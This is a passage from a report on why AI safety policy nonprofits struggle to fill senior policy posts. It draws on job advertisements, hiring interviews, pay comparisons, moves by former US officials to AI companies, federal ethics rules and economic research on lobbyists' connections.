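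IAPS's policy director post was still open almost 15 weeks after the preferred application date. According to IAPS's *The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy Appoints Jenny Marron*, Marron joined in October 2024 to direct policy and engagement, after serving at the National Security Council and the State Department. She did well enough that IAPS made her executive director, which created the vacancy. Small organisations that need leaders as badly as they need policy staff will probably keep losing senior policy hires to promotion.

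It is unclear whether IAPS and CivAI have since filled their posts. CivAI asks for only two years' experience, so a slow search there would be weaker evidence about senior hiring. The four posts are also a biased sample, because a nonprofit that quickly hired a senior person through its contacts would not have advertised.

### Who the interviewers spoke to

Most of the interviews were about other kinds of staff. The main exception is Sam Clarke's small 2023 project, the fullest account Zurek found of what governance employers want. Clarke held semi-structured interviews with a few people who hired for research organisations, think tanks and AI companies. All of them wanted people who could turn a general aim into a concrete proposal for a government or a company. Clarke thought such people were scarce because few have both the judgment to tell whether a policy would do good overall and the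 knowledge of who inside an agency would have to do what.

Two of Clarke's findings don't fit well with what applicants report now. Clarke found that experience inside the relevant institution was very helpful to candidates but not essential. Some employers also told Clarke that junior researchers put too much effort into learning who was doing what in AI governance, which they considered easy to pick up later. Either employers have changed their minds since 2023, or they screen for something they don't think matters much. Clarke's interviews are also dated. GovAI had no Washington office then, and the AI governance team at Rethink Priorities, one of the employers Clarke describes, has since become IAPS.

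Zurek's review, published in May 2026, rests mainly on other people's posts and documents and on conversations with several people who work in the field. She formally interviewed only five people, all senior operations professionals. The eight groups of skills in her policy section, from knowledge of institutions to statistics, describe good policy staff rather than record whom employers hired or turned down.

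The two 2026 interview studies described earlier were mainly about "generalists", meaning people in operations, management and organisation building. To hear from employers, the interviewers approached about 20 organisations and completed seven interviews, one of them a repeat interview with the same person, and received one written answer. Most of these organisations did governance work or trained newcomers, so their staff knew the policy world, but the questions weren't about policy jobs. The larger study added 18 experienced professionals, averaging about 15 years' work, and seven people who lead organisations or recruit for them.

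Most of the 18 professionals came to the study through publicity for the earlier article about how hard it is to enter the field, so people who had found a job easily had less reason to get in touch. The interviewers didn't separate those who had succeeded from those still trying, and they disclose that they are trying to move into AI safety themselves. Their interviews are good evidence that certain problems exist but poor evidence of how common they are.

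MATS concluded from its interviews, which were mostly about technical research, that organisations lack senior researchers to supervise juniors, and so hire only juniors who need little supervision. Policy has a similar problem, but the shortage of senior researchers matters mainly because they teach juniors, while a head of policy also has to be someone whose calls a committee's staff director will return. An organisation can't make up for lacking such a person by training its juniors better.

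### Experience, commitment and knowledge of AI

One explanation for the empty posts is that employers want several things at once. The job advertisements support this, although employers differ on which requirements they will relax. GovAI asks for a record of working effectively in Washington, a strong understanding of AI policy, good judgment about research and the ability to develop staff. It also wants people excited by its mission, which it describes in moderate terms that include AI's benefits as well as its risks. IAPS doesn't list commitment to reducing AI risk as a qualification, but "strongly" prefers experience in frontier AI policy, meaning policy on the most advanced systems.

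ControlAI, a 501(c)(4) that campaigns to prohibit superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), makes the opposite choice. In its *Policy Advisor* advertisement, the group looks for former congressional staff, people from national security and people with strong conservative networks to brief members of Congress. It says it isn't looking for experience in AI safety, because committed people can learn most of what they need quickly. But applicants must believe that preventing extinction from superintelligence is one of the most important things they could do, and many officials who would happily work on AI policy don't believe that.

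Each extra requirement sharply cuts the pool of candidates. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people in Washington have the seniority and contacts for GovAI's job. If one in five knows AI policy well, one in five has directed serious research and one in five cares enough about the mission to take the job, eight people are left, assuming the three traits are unrelated. GovAI also has to reach those eight when they are ready to move. An employer willing to teach AI policy to the new hire would have 40 candidates instead. GovAI leaves some room for this, since it will consider people for other roles that could grow into head of US policy.

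Employers disagree about which requirement to relax. In the 2026 interviews, some put mission alignment first because they thought a committed person could learn the rest. Others put professional skill first and argued that anyone who applies for an AI safety job at current salaries has already shown commitment. A grantmaker told Zurek that experienced people from outside the community don't always work out, and that it is usually better to hire a young person who shares the organisation's values and give them time to learn. The grantmaker was talking about grantmaking, where a beginner can learn out of public view, but a beginner in a senior policy post would learn in front of the officials the organisation wants to impress.

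The best evidence for relaxing the knowledge requirement is one employer's account, given in an interview, of hiring a senior professional with no AI safety experience to manage relations with outside institutions, the job closest to policy in either study. The employer said the person learned enough in weeks and greatly improved the organisation's efficiency. Employers are probably more likely to recall hires like this than ones that went badly, but the case at least shows that such a hire can succeed.

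### Screening and referrals

Applicants tend to favour another explanation, that employers look at the wrong things. One organisation received 670 applications for one special projects job. Reviewers reportedly spend between 30 seconds and about five minutes on each application, so 670 would take roughly 6 to 56 hours. With that many to read, reviewers are likely to look for things they recognise. Someone who has spent a career in AI safety will recognise a MATS fellowship, but may not know that "professional staff member" on a House committee can be a senior job.

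People who hire gave similar accounts in interviews. Five described screening for values in ways that actually tested familiarity with the community, such as asking which events and programmes a candidate had taken part in or noting whether they used the right vocabulary. A career official who cared deeply about AI risk could do badly on such a screen, while a recent graduate who had been to two conferences could do well. This confuses knowing the community with sharing its values, and employers probably lose some good people as a result. Three organisations also admitted that they had trouble judging credentials from outside the field.

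Employers also have reasons to distrust an impressive record. One organisation found that candidates with strong operations backgrounds did surprisingly badly in work trials, while a less obvious candidate excelled. Recruiters now see many résumés written with AI and tailored so closely to the advertisement that they can't be genuine. Seven of the experienced professionals described employers as cautious, and in some accounts employers explicitly preferred leaving a post empty to hiring the wrong person. That caution is easier to defend for policy jobs, because the person will speak for the organisation in congressional offices, and an office that gets bad advice once may not meet the organisation again. But leaving a post empty also does harm, and the harm is serious if the important decisions about AI will come in the next few years.

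The worst accounts of slow hiring don't match what policy employers advertise. One senior professional described eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. IAPS lists five stages and asks applicants to spend at most two hours on the form. ControlAI expects most candidates to finish in four to six weeks, and GovAI's process for its chief of staff has three main stages, including a paid work test. Actual searches may take longer than planned, but these plans don't suggest that policy nonprofits exhaust candidates with tests.

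Hiring through personal networks is well documented for operations jobs. Four of the employers in the smaller study named a personal connection as the most common route to a job, and all but one of the others implied it. In policy, the candidates an organisation reaches depend on whose network it uses. An organisation that hires through AI safety contacts will rarely meet a Senate counsel, whereas an executive director who has worked at the National Security Council can call former colleagues. It isn't known how many senior policy hires are made through personal networks.

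To keep connections out of its formal process, IAPS asks candidates not to request meetings with staff involved in the hiring, and declines such requests. This is fair to outsiders, but it may deter the people IAPS most wants. Senior officials often move after several private conversations about what the job involves and how secure the funding is, and some won't apply until they have had them. GovAI seems to be moving towards a more personal approach. It has advertised for a programme manager whose first-year projects might include expanding its referrals and piloting a programme for senior visitors, which would let an official and the organisation try each other out.

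### Whether the applicants have the right government experience

The experienced people who get turned away may not be suited to the policy posts. The 18 professionals came from technology, policy, law, consulting, government, healthcare, communications, operations and education. The published account doesn't give the number who had worked in government or applied for a policy job. Someone who spent 20 years managing technology products could have good reason to feel badly treated and still be unsuited to lead GovAI's work in Washington. If most of the 18 were like that, their frustration would be consistent with GovAI's vacancy.

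MATS reported the same gap from the employers' side, naming direct government experience as what governance candidates most often lacked. But two people with at least 25 years' experience, one in government and the other in international policy, described groups of colleagues who were thinking of moving to AI safety. Several interviewees also said that recent upheaval in government employment had put experienced people on the job market.

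Some experienced applicants from government may meet prejudice in AI safety. In response to the larger study, a public health specialist who had spent most of a 20-year career in federal, state and local government wrote that several people in the field had told her former government employees were too rigid and rule-bound for it. She pointed out that public health work often means designing responses to new problems without enough information or money. This is one account, and the remarks came up in general conversation and about specific projects, not in a job interview. But an employer who believed them would reject experience that others call scarce.

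Different kinds of government experience also aren't interchangeable. IAPS would prefer someone who has worked on technology or national security in Congress or the executive branch, and GovAI wants people who have been effective in Washington. Twenty years in a state health department wouldn't meet either description, though it might be excellent preparation for work on AI and pandemics. The shortage employers describe is probably of people who know how federal technology and security policy gets made, a much smaller group than former government employees.

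People in that smaller group could probably acquire the missing context without leaving their jobs. GovAI runs a free part-time course on AI policy for professionals in US government and think tanks. It takes five hours a week for 12 weeks, with sessions held after office hours. The course won't make anyone an expert, but it should cover the vocabulary that people struggle with in interviews. The full-time fellowship in Washington is harder for a senior official to do, because it would usually mean taking three months' leave or resigning.

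The explanation that best fits the unfilled policy posts is that they require several rare qualities at once. The evidence for poor screening and closed networks is stronger in operations, where many capable people apply and employers struggle to tell them apart. Poor screening could also be a problem in policy, but it matters less if few suitable officials apply.

### Runway, standing and bonuses

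Even an official who has everything the employer wants may decline a job for reasons other than salary. In *On Meeting the Legitimate Needs of Mid-Career Talent*, Schons names three needs that small mission-driven organisations often fail to meet: job security, a role that looks good on a CV and reasonable pay. He draws on interviews from the previous year with senior people in AI assurance, the testing and auditing of AI systems, but doesn't say how many raised each point. He extends the argument to other public-interest fields himself, and none of the evidence comes directly from policy staff.

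His minimum for job security is two years of secured funding. One-year grants are normal in philanthropy, and people early in their careers can live with them, but someone with a mortgage and children usually can't. He notes that even start-ups tend to raise enough for 18 to 24 months. He doesn't object to reviews after six and 12 months, as long as the money is available if the work goes well.

How much this matters to policy staff depends on where they work now. Career civil servants give up strong job protection, although many can later return to federal service without competing against the general public. House staff can lose their jobs at the next election, and political appointees expect to leave with the administration, so a two-year guarantee might be an improvement for them. Neither GovAI nor IAPS states in its advertisement how long the post is funded. GovAI spent $11.9 million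 in 2025, almost double the year before, and a candidate could reasonably ask what happens if donors stop funding growth. GovAI gives its research fellows two-year contracts, which meets Schons's minimum, so it could presumably promise a head of US policy at least as much.

A move to a small nonprofit can look like a demotion. Schons's example of an attractive role has a $2 million budget, at least five staff to hire and manage, and regular contact with senior leaders. GovAI's job would probably meet that standard, since it comes with a team of six researchers that could grow to dozens. The IAPS job includes a seat on the leadership team but may have only two direct reports. ControlAI's advisers might spend a morning emailing dozens of congressional staffers, some of whom will ignore them. A former legislative director who used to receive such emails may not want to send them, even with the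 senior title that ControlAI offers exceptional candidates.

Schons puts the largest reasonable pay cut at around 50 percent for someone who keeps similar responsibilities. The estimate uses pay data from Carta, which manages shares and salary benchmarks for start-ups. In research and operations jobs, dropping from the 90th percentile of pay to the 25th lowers salary by about 40 percent. Moving from a large company to a medium one takes off roughly another 10 percent, and moving from medium to small another 10. Together, these reductions leave about 49 percent of the original salary. The estimate measures how much salaries differ between employers, not how large a cut people will accept, and the data don't cover policy jobs.

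If the limit is roughly right, nonprofits can afford most officials but only some company staff. Even a senior executive at the top of the federal scale would take a pay cut far below the limit by moving to the top of GovAI's or IAPS's range. Someone at the midpoint of Anthropic's policy salaries would lose 41 percent at GovAI's midpoint and 50 percent at IAPS's, not counting shares. With the previous section's hypothetical share grant, worth $100,000 a year, the loss at GovAI rises to 55 percent.

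Schons also argues that nonprofits struggle most to recruit the strongest candidates, because companies reward these people mainly through bonuses and shares, which can exceed their salary. This applies less to people coming from government. Career members of the Senior Executive Service can earn performance awards of 5 to 20 percent of salary, but nobody in government receives shares. These candidates would welcome a bonus, but it probably wouldn't be decisive. The length of the funding may well be decisive. Before the search begins, a nonprofit can ask its donor for a two-year grant that covers the post.

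## Where former officials go after government

Since January 2025 the US federal government has lost senior staff at an unusual rate, including some who made its technology and security policy. AI companies have hired dozens of former officials in recent years, but public records show only a handful joining AI safety nonprofits.

### How many senior officials have left

The number of career members of the Senior Executive Service fell from 8,127 at the end of the Biden administration to 5,837 in January 2026, the lowest since at least 1998, according to *The Politicization of Federal Leadership* by the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies the civil service. Agencies also promoted or hired some new executives in that time, so more than 2,290 left. The decline may have stopped since then. The whole service, including political appointees, had 6,647 members in April, according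 to the Congressional Research Service's *The Senior Executive Service* (2026). That is about 40 more than the sum of the Partnership's January figures.

Political appointees almost all leave when the presidency changes party. Most of those who don't need Senate confirmation are non-career senior executives or Schedule C appointees, who fill confidential and policy jobs from junior assistant to chief of staff. In 2024, Biden had as many as 774 non-career senior executives and 1,686 Schedule C appointees, so up to about 2,460 people in these two groups left office around January 2025. The Partnership for Public Service's *Quick exits* counts 934 departures from the same groups in Trump's first 18 months, more than twice as many as under Obama or Biden. In *Trump appointees confirmed by the Senate are exiting their jobs*, Newhouse (2026) reported that Senate-confirmed officials were also leaving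 in record numbers.

Together these figures come to roughly 5,700 people, but most of them never worked on technology or national security. About half of senior executive posts are reserved for career staff, to keep work such as auditing, tax enforcement and contract administration out of politics. There is no official figure for the share of leavers with relevant experience. The pool would be about 280 people if the share were one in 20, 570 if it were one in ten and 1,100 if it were one in five, and some of these people have retired.

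Fewer former officials come from Congress. Each of its 535 voting members usually has a chief of staff and a legislative director, but most of these staff cover every subject from farming to veterans' benefits. The specialists mainly work for committees such as Armed Services, Intelligence and Commerce. Perhaps a few hundred senior congressional staff handle technology or security at any time, and some of them leave every year.

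Headline figures for federal departures are a poor guide to how many senior staff left. Pew Research Center's *Federal workforce shrank 10% in Trump's first year back in office* (2026) reports that 348,219 people left federal employment in 2025, but that the cuts fell disproportionately on younger and less experienced workers. Pew's more useful breakdown by department shows that the State Department lost 19 percent of its staff and the Commerce Department, which controls technology exports and tests AI models, lost 14 percent. OPM's *Workforce Changes* (2026) puts the federal workforce's net loss between Trump's inauguration and September 2026 at 258,108 people.

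Some of the departing officials ran AI policy. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), David Sacks, one of the main White House advisers on AI, had left by June to join the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. His colleague Sriram Krishnan planned to leave by the end of that month. Thomas Lind, head of policy for the National Cyber Director, also planned to leave.

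### Thirteen documented moves

The table lists 13 people who took up a new post between January 2025 and early November 2026 after holding a government post that dealt with AI or national security. An employer, an official biography or a news report documents each move. The list isn't a representative sample, because press coverage favours famous people and large employers and could easily miss a committee lawyer who joined a charity with five staff. The table also excludes law and lobbying firms, a traditional destination for former officials.

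| Person | Government post | New post | Kind of destination | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarun Chhabra | Technology coordinator, National Security Council | Head of national security policy, Anthropic | AI company | 2025 |
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director, US AI Safety Institute | Head of Beneficial Deployments, Anthropic | AI company | March 2025 |
| Dean Ball | White House adviser on AI | Head of Strategic Futures, OpenAI | AI company | June 2026 |
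| Dan Driscoll | Secretary of the Army | Senior counsellor, OpenAI | AI company | November 2026 |
| Isaac Harris | Defense Department adviser on China; House China committee | Executive director, Frontier Security Institute | AI safety nonprofit | June 2026 |
| Jeremy Pelter | Acting Secretary of Commerce | Chief operating officer, Frontier Security Institute | AI safety nonprofit | June 2026 |
| Christine Wormuth | Secretary of the Army | President, Nuclear Threat Initiative | Other security nonprofit | By February 2026 |
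| Daniel Remler | AI policy adviser, State Department | Senior fellow, Center for a New American Security | General think tank | December 2025 |
| Ben Buchanan | White House special adviser on AI | Assistant professor, Johns Hopkins | University | By January 2026 |
| Paul Christiano | Senior adviser at the government's AI testing centre | Director, OpenAI Foundation | Board seat | September 2026 |
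| David Cohen | Deputy director, CIA | Anthropic advisory council | Advisory seat | August 2025 |
| Jill Hruby | Head of the National Nuclear Security Administration | Anthropic advisory council | Advisory seat | August 2025 |
| Dave Luber | Director of cybersecurity, National Security Agency | Anthropic advisory council | Advisory seat | August 2025 |

Chhabra is the kind of person a nonprofit would most want as head of policy. He led the development of US export controls and investment restrictions, according to Aspen Security Forum's *Tarun Chhabra*, and coordinated technology competition with China for four years. Kelly moved fastest, leaving the AI Safety Institute in early February 2025 (Insurance Journal, 2025). She was at Anthropic in March, according to The Daily Beast's *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump*.

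Former officials who join AI companies don't necessarily work on AI risk. Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly* describes Kelly's job as making sure that AI benefits humanity. Driscoll will advise OpenAI on how advanced AI can improve national security and cybersecurity, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI taps former US army secretary Dan Driscoll for national security role* (2026). Ball was a main author of Trump's AI Action Plan and now leads a new policy team, according to The Next Web's *Ahead of its IPO, OpenAI hires Trump’s AI-policy architect* (2026). Of the four, Chhabra's job looks most like one at a nonprofit.

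*CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026) is the source for both moves to an AI safety nonprofit. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco charity concerned with large-scale risks from AI, set up the Frontier Security Institute in Washington to connect AI developers with the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and Congress. Harris spent 23 years in the Navy before his policy jobs, and came to the institute from a company, Exiger, rather than straight from government. Pelter, who has nearly two decades of federal service, will run operations. The center placed both men in a new organisation in their own field, with Harris in charge, so neither had to join a group of much younger researchers and learn its vocabulary. Other nonprofits may find this approach easier to copy than Anthropic's pay.

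Some older or undated moves also show that officials will work for AI policy nonprofits. Jenny Marron moved to IAPS three months before the period the table covers. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group led by the former congressman Brad Carson, lists several former officials on its staff but doesn't give their start dates. They include a former chief of staff to Senator Amy Klobuchar, a former senior adviser at the Commerce Department bureau that handles export controls, and a former senior defence official. The group may employ more people with this background than the rest of the table's nonprofits combined.

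Remler's move shows how reorganisation puts experienced people on the job market. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) said he had led AI policy in a State Department technology office that it describes as "former". Wormuth offers a comparison from a neighbouring field. She now leads the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a charity that works on nuclear, biological and emerging technology threats. Driscoll, who also ran the Army, back to back with her, advises OpenAI. One pair proves little, but Wormuth's move shows that some people of that rank will work for nonprofits.

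Think tank staff also leave for companies. In August 2026 Anthropic hired Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice and Obama White House aide, to run its global affairs, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*. He had been president of the Carnegie Endowment, a well-known general think tank in Washington, until July.

### What a count of company hires leaves out

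The largest count of former officials in the AI industry comes from the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group that opposes corporate influence on government. Its *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) names more than 100 senior Biden staff who moved into the industry. A follow-up, *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026), counts 22 at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic, nine at Meta and three at Palantir. More than half went to other employers, and the group includes chip makers, consultancies and venture capital firms in its definition of the industry.

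The total also combines different periods. Claw Times, a news timeline that retells an investigation by the magazine Jacobin, dates several of OpenAI's best-known hires to 2024, including Katrina Mulligan from the Defense Department and Morgan Dwyer from the programme that subsidises chip factories. These hires left while the administration they served was still in office, so the firings and resignations of 2025 did not cause their departures.

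The Project found these people by searching for former Biden officials at AI firms. It did not search charities, universities or think tanks, so there is no way to calculate the ratio of industry to nonprofit hires from its count. The count does show that industry demand is large compared with the supply. If a tenth of Biden's roughly 2,460 non-confirmed appointees worked on technology or security, that was about 250 people. The industry has hired more than 100 of his former staff, though not all came from those fields.

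A low number of moves to nonprofits may mean only that nonprofits made few offers. Refusals leave no public record, so the number of moves doesn't show how many officials turned nonprofits down. The 2026 advertisements from GovAI, IAPS, CivAI and the Federation of American Scientists covered only five posts, compared with OpenAI's 22 hires.

By contrast, the slow searches at GovAI and IAPS suggest a shortage of willing people. The two employers could settle the question by publishing how many people they approached, how many reached an offer and how many declined, without naming anyone. Neither appears to have done so.

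### Support that doesn't require a new job

Some former officials help with AI risk without working on it full-time, for example by signing public statements. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The signatories included Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser. Their signatures show reporters and legislators that concern about AI isn't confined to computer scientists. But signing takes only minutes, and it is less risky for people whose government careers are probably over than for younger officials who hope to be appointed again.

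Companies seem to use part-time advisory and board seats more than nonprofits do. Anthropic (2025) set up its advisory council to help it support the US government and allied democracies in keeping their technological advantage. The 11 members, listed in ExecutiveBiz's *Anthropic Forms Advisory Council*, include the former senators Jon Tester and Roy Blunt, and Patrick Shanahan, a former acting secretary of defense. In February 2026 Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, joined the company's board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump’s first term* (2026). These seats are at least as much about winning government customers and good relations as about safety.

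Christiano's appointment is more closely related to AI risk. The OpenAI Foundation has put him on the committee that oversees safety and security across OpenAI. He founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, and later evaluated advanced models for the Commerce Department. He may do more to reduce risk on the committee than he would in many full-time policy jobs.

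Former officials can also hold part-time roles alongside a main job. Chhabra is a visiting fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution, according to *Tarun Chhabra Bio* (2026), published by the USCC, a congressional commission on China. Buchanan holds a university post, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Ben Buchanan*, and has also advised Anthropic, according to the Daily Beast. Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security and sits on both Anthropic's advisory council and the trust that helps govern the company. A general think tank can therefore share senior people with an AI company, and some readers will doubt its independence when it writes about that company.

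A nonprofit can also use former officials as outside advisers. Americans for Responsible Innovation has six outside advisers, including Tim Ryan, who chaired a House appropriations subcommittee. An adviser like that can make a few introductions and read a draft, but won't go from office to office explaining an amendment. Advisers can therefore supplement a senior hire but are a poor replacement for one.

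### Why officials hesitate

Doubt about the risk is the most obvious reason to decline. Officials learn what their superiors take seriously, and that has changed quickly. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone, who works at a British think tank focused on extreme risks, contrasts Britain's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 with the Paris summit of early 2025, where Vice President JD Vance said he wasn't there to talk about AI safety. Someone who spent 2025 hearing that message at work might think a nonprofit with "safety" in its mission had chosen a losing cause. Whittlestone suggests proposals that also serve other government aims, such as crisis preparation or a better understanding of AI capabilities. That approach should also help with recruitment, because a former defence official may care about a cyberattack on the power grid without accepting any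 argument about superintelligence.

No public survey seems to have asked former senior officials how serious they think AI risk is or whether they would take a job working on it. Their views must therefore be inferred from speeches, signed statements and job changes, all of which come from people willing to act publicly.

Hiring former officials can also create political problems. Varnham O'Regan, in *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach*, reported that Anthropic's hiring of several Biden staff in 2025 had aggravated Trump officials who worked on AI. Anthropic then spent months looking for a head of government relations and nearly hired a Republican, but called it off and promoted an insider. If a company with Anthropic's money found that search hard, higher salaries alone probably won't give nonprofits a staff with contacts in both parties.

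Nonprofits are also politically exposed through their donors. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* covers Buchanan's part in restricting chip exports to China. It also mentions that Moskovitz, who funds much of the AI safety field, once pledged $20 million to help defeat Trump. A Republican lawyer who hopes to serve in this administration has to consider how a reporter would describe a salary paid with Moskovitz's money.

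Officials from both parties have reason to worry that the job they take after government could keep them from returning. The Revolving Door Project argues that a future Democratic administration should keep people who joined AI companies out of its senior ranks, especially in AI policy or procurement. Democrats who take that argument seriously would have a reason to prefer a nonprofit, provided it didn't take industry money. The Congressional Research Service describes a 2025 order that gave political appointees a majority on the boards that recommend candidates for career posts in the Senior Executive Service. A civil servant who leaves for a group that criticises the administration could reasonably expect trouble with such a board when trying to return.

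Changes to the civil service have also made the option of returning to government less valuable. The Partnership expects a new job category, Schedule Policy/Career, to remove protections from tens of thousands of staff in roles that influence policy. Officials who could return only to unprotected jobs give up less by leaving. This may make nonprofits more attractive over time, along with every other employer outside government.

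### What the ethics rules forbid

The main federal law on former officials, section 207 of title 18 of the US Code, limits whom they may contact on someone else's behalf. It doesn't stop them from joining a nonprofit, a company or a law firm, and in most cases they can advise colleagues on strategy from their first day.

Federal law permanently bars former executive branch officials from representing anyone else before the executive branch or the courts on a matter involving specific parties, such as a contract or an investigation, if they worked on it personally and substantially. The ban lasts two years for matters that were only under their responsibility in their last year. Before Kelly left, the AI Safety Institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release. Somebody who had negotiated one of those agreements could join the company but couldn't argue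 its side of that agreement to the government. General legislation and most regulations don't involve specific parties, so the permanent ban rarely affects the work nonprofits want done.

For a year after leaving government, a senior official may not ask their old department, on a new employer's behalf, to take official action. The ban covers career executives whose basic pay is at least 86.5 percent of Level II of the Executive Schedule, or $197,220 in 2026. Cabinet secretaries and a few others face a two-year ban that covers a wider list of people they can't approach. None of these limits stops a former executive branch official from talking to Congress about a bill.

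Senior congressional staff face a separate one-year lobbying ban if they were paid at least 75 percent of a member's salary, a threshold that is currently $130,500. A House member's former aide may not lobby that member or the member's staff, and a House committee's former aide may not lobby the committee. Former Senate staff may not lobby anyone in the Senate. A former Senate legislative director who earned $140,000 could therefore brief House offices immediately, but colleagues would have to handle the Senate for a year.

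The one-year bans don't apply to people carrying out their duties as employees of an accredited university, an exemption most charities don't get. A former State Department official at a Georgetown research centre could therefore call the State Department, while the same person at GovAI would have to wait. A nonprofit that hires a senior official mainly for contacts in one department should expect much less from them in the first year. The bans would matter less for a job like the IAPS policy director's, because setting priorities and advising researchers don't require contact with the old department.

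A different law, section 208 of the same title, applies before an official leaves. An official negotiating for a job must stay out of government matters that affect the prospective employer's finances. This is usually easier with a small charity than with a company that sells to the government and faces its regulators. Company shares can also complicate a return to government, according to *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a report by the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group. The report adds that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets agencies borrow staff from some outside organisations and share the cost, excludes for-profit companies. An official who expects to move in and out of government several times may therefore find a nonprofit more practical.

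Section 207 applies to both companies and nonprofits, so it can't explain why companies hire more former officials. It may still be harder on small nonprofits. OpenAI can give a new hire internal work for a year while a colleague contacts officials, but a charity with one policy director has no one else to make those contacts.

### Whether 2026 has changed anyone's mind

The best-publicised moves of autumn 2026 were to OpenAI and its foundation. When Christiano joined the foundation's board in September, Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reported criticism that AI companies were recruiting senior officials to influence regulation. Driscoll's appointment followed in November, after he had resigned amid months of tension with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. That tension was a reason to leave the Pentagon, but it isn't evidence that he had become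 more concerned about AI. The Frontier Security Institute made its hires in early June, before most of the year's events could have influenced them.

Hiring also lags behind changes in opinion. An official who became alarmed in August might still be interviewing or serving out their notice. Any effect of this summer on nonprofits' staffing would mostly appear in 2027, and only if the nonprofits have jobs to offer by then.

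## Economic research on pay, mission and political connections

AI companies pay former officials far more than nonprofits do, but career records don't show what the companies get for the money. Economists have studied this question in lobbying, where US law requires firms to disclose their fees and name the people who did the work. Others have run experiments in Mexico, Zambia and Uganda to test the common worry that better rewards for public service jobs attract people who care less about the cause.

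### What clients pay former staffers for

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 required lobbying firms to report every six months what each client paid and which lobbyists served that client. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving door lobbyists*, matched these reports to the careers of former congressional staff. When a senator left office, lobbyists who had worked for that senator brought in about 21 percent less revenue. The paper's figure of 24 percent is an approximation from a regression on the logarithm of revenue.

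The sample in their 2011 manuscript was 1,113 former staffers who lobbied between 1998 and 2008. Of these, 233 had a former boss who left Congress, including 88 whose boss was a senator. The economists compared each lobbyist's revenue before and after the departure. The benchmark was former staffers whose old bosses belonged to the same party and chamber but stayed in office. A lobbyist's talent doesn't change when a senator leaves, so it can't explain a sudden fall in revenue, even if senators hire people who would earn well anyway. Revenue showed no clear trend beforehand, dropped within six months and was still about 20 percent lower three years later.

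For the median lobbyist, the loss was about $182,000 a year in contract revenue, not salary. The measure credits each lobbyist with the full value of every contract they worked on, even when several colleagues shared it, and the data don't show how much of the loss came out of the lobbyist's own pay.

The loss also depended on the senator's committee. It was 36 percent for the Finance Committee and 31 percent for Appropriations, which controls spending. Former staff of senators on neither committee had no measurable loss. Links to House members mattered less on average, but the loss was 35 percent for links to members of Ways and Means, the House's tax committee. The sample was too small to test other committees individually, including Commerce and Armed Services, which matter more for AI.

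Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014) compared the price of contacts with the price of expertise in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, using lobbying reports from 1999 to 2008 that named about 37,000 lobbyists. They counted lobbyists as connected to a politician if they had given money to that politician's campaign, and as specialists if they worked on a narrow range of issues. A relevant connection on the team raised the price of a report by 8 to 10 percent, and a relevant specialist raised it by 3 to 5 percent. The average report was worth $63,200, so a connection added roughly $5,000 to $6,300. The paper estimates that this adds up to more than $116,000 a year for a lobbyist who uses a connection on every report.

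The premium for expertise disappeared in comparisons of the same lobbyist on different teams, while lobbyists with at least five connections still raised the price by about 6 to 10 percent. White House experience added 12 to 15 percent even after accounting for connections. Lobbyists also changed subject to stay with their politicians. If a legislator moved from a health committee to a defence committee, lobbyists who had donated to that legislator were more likely to start working on defence.

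Campaign donations are a crude sign of relationships because they miss people like a former committee lawyer who never gives money but can call many of the staff. McCrain (2018) studied that kind of contact and found that former staffers who knew more people still working in Congress brought in more lobbying revenue. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues counted only the link to a former boss, so they probably understated the value of a whole network.

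### What a nonprofit gets for the premium

Political contacts lose value when the officials leave office, so a nonprofit paying extra for them should find out how long those officials are likely to stay. The one-year lobbying ban on former senior Senate staff also shortens the time the contacts are fully useful. If a nonprofit hires a senator's legislative director for $40,000 a year more than it would pay an equally able person without the contacts, and the senator retires two years later, it will have paid $80,000 extra for one year of full access to that office.

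Lobbyists' pay also depends on which party is in power. Bertrand and colleagues found that Republican lobbyists earned up to 30 percent more than Democratic ones in the first year of George W. Bush's second term, and that the gap changed with control of Congress and the White House. If a small nonprofit can afford only one senior hire, that person's value to it therefore depends partly on the next election.

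Most of what a former staffer offers remains after the boss leaves office. When the economists divided each contract among the lobbyists who worked on it, former staffers brought in about $350,000 a year each, against $170,000 for lobbyists without government experience. A quarter less would still be over $260,000. The remaining value could come from other contacts, from knowing how a bill moves, or from the ability that got them hired by a senator. The study can't separate these, but a job like the IAPS policy director's draws on all of them.

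The low price of expertise suggests that the expertise nonprofits already have is easier to replace than connections. When spending on an issue surged, mostly non-specialists moved into it, and the specialists' average revenue didn't rise. Bertrand and colleagues suggest that a lobbyist need not be an expert, because a firm can bring one in from industry or a university. For a nonprofit that has a dozen good researchers but nobody who knows the committee staff, this supports hiring one well-connected person to get the researchers meetings, which is close to the hub-and-spoke arrangement at IAPS.

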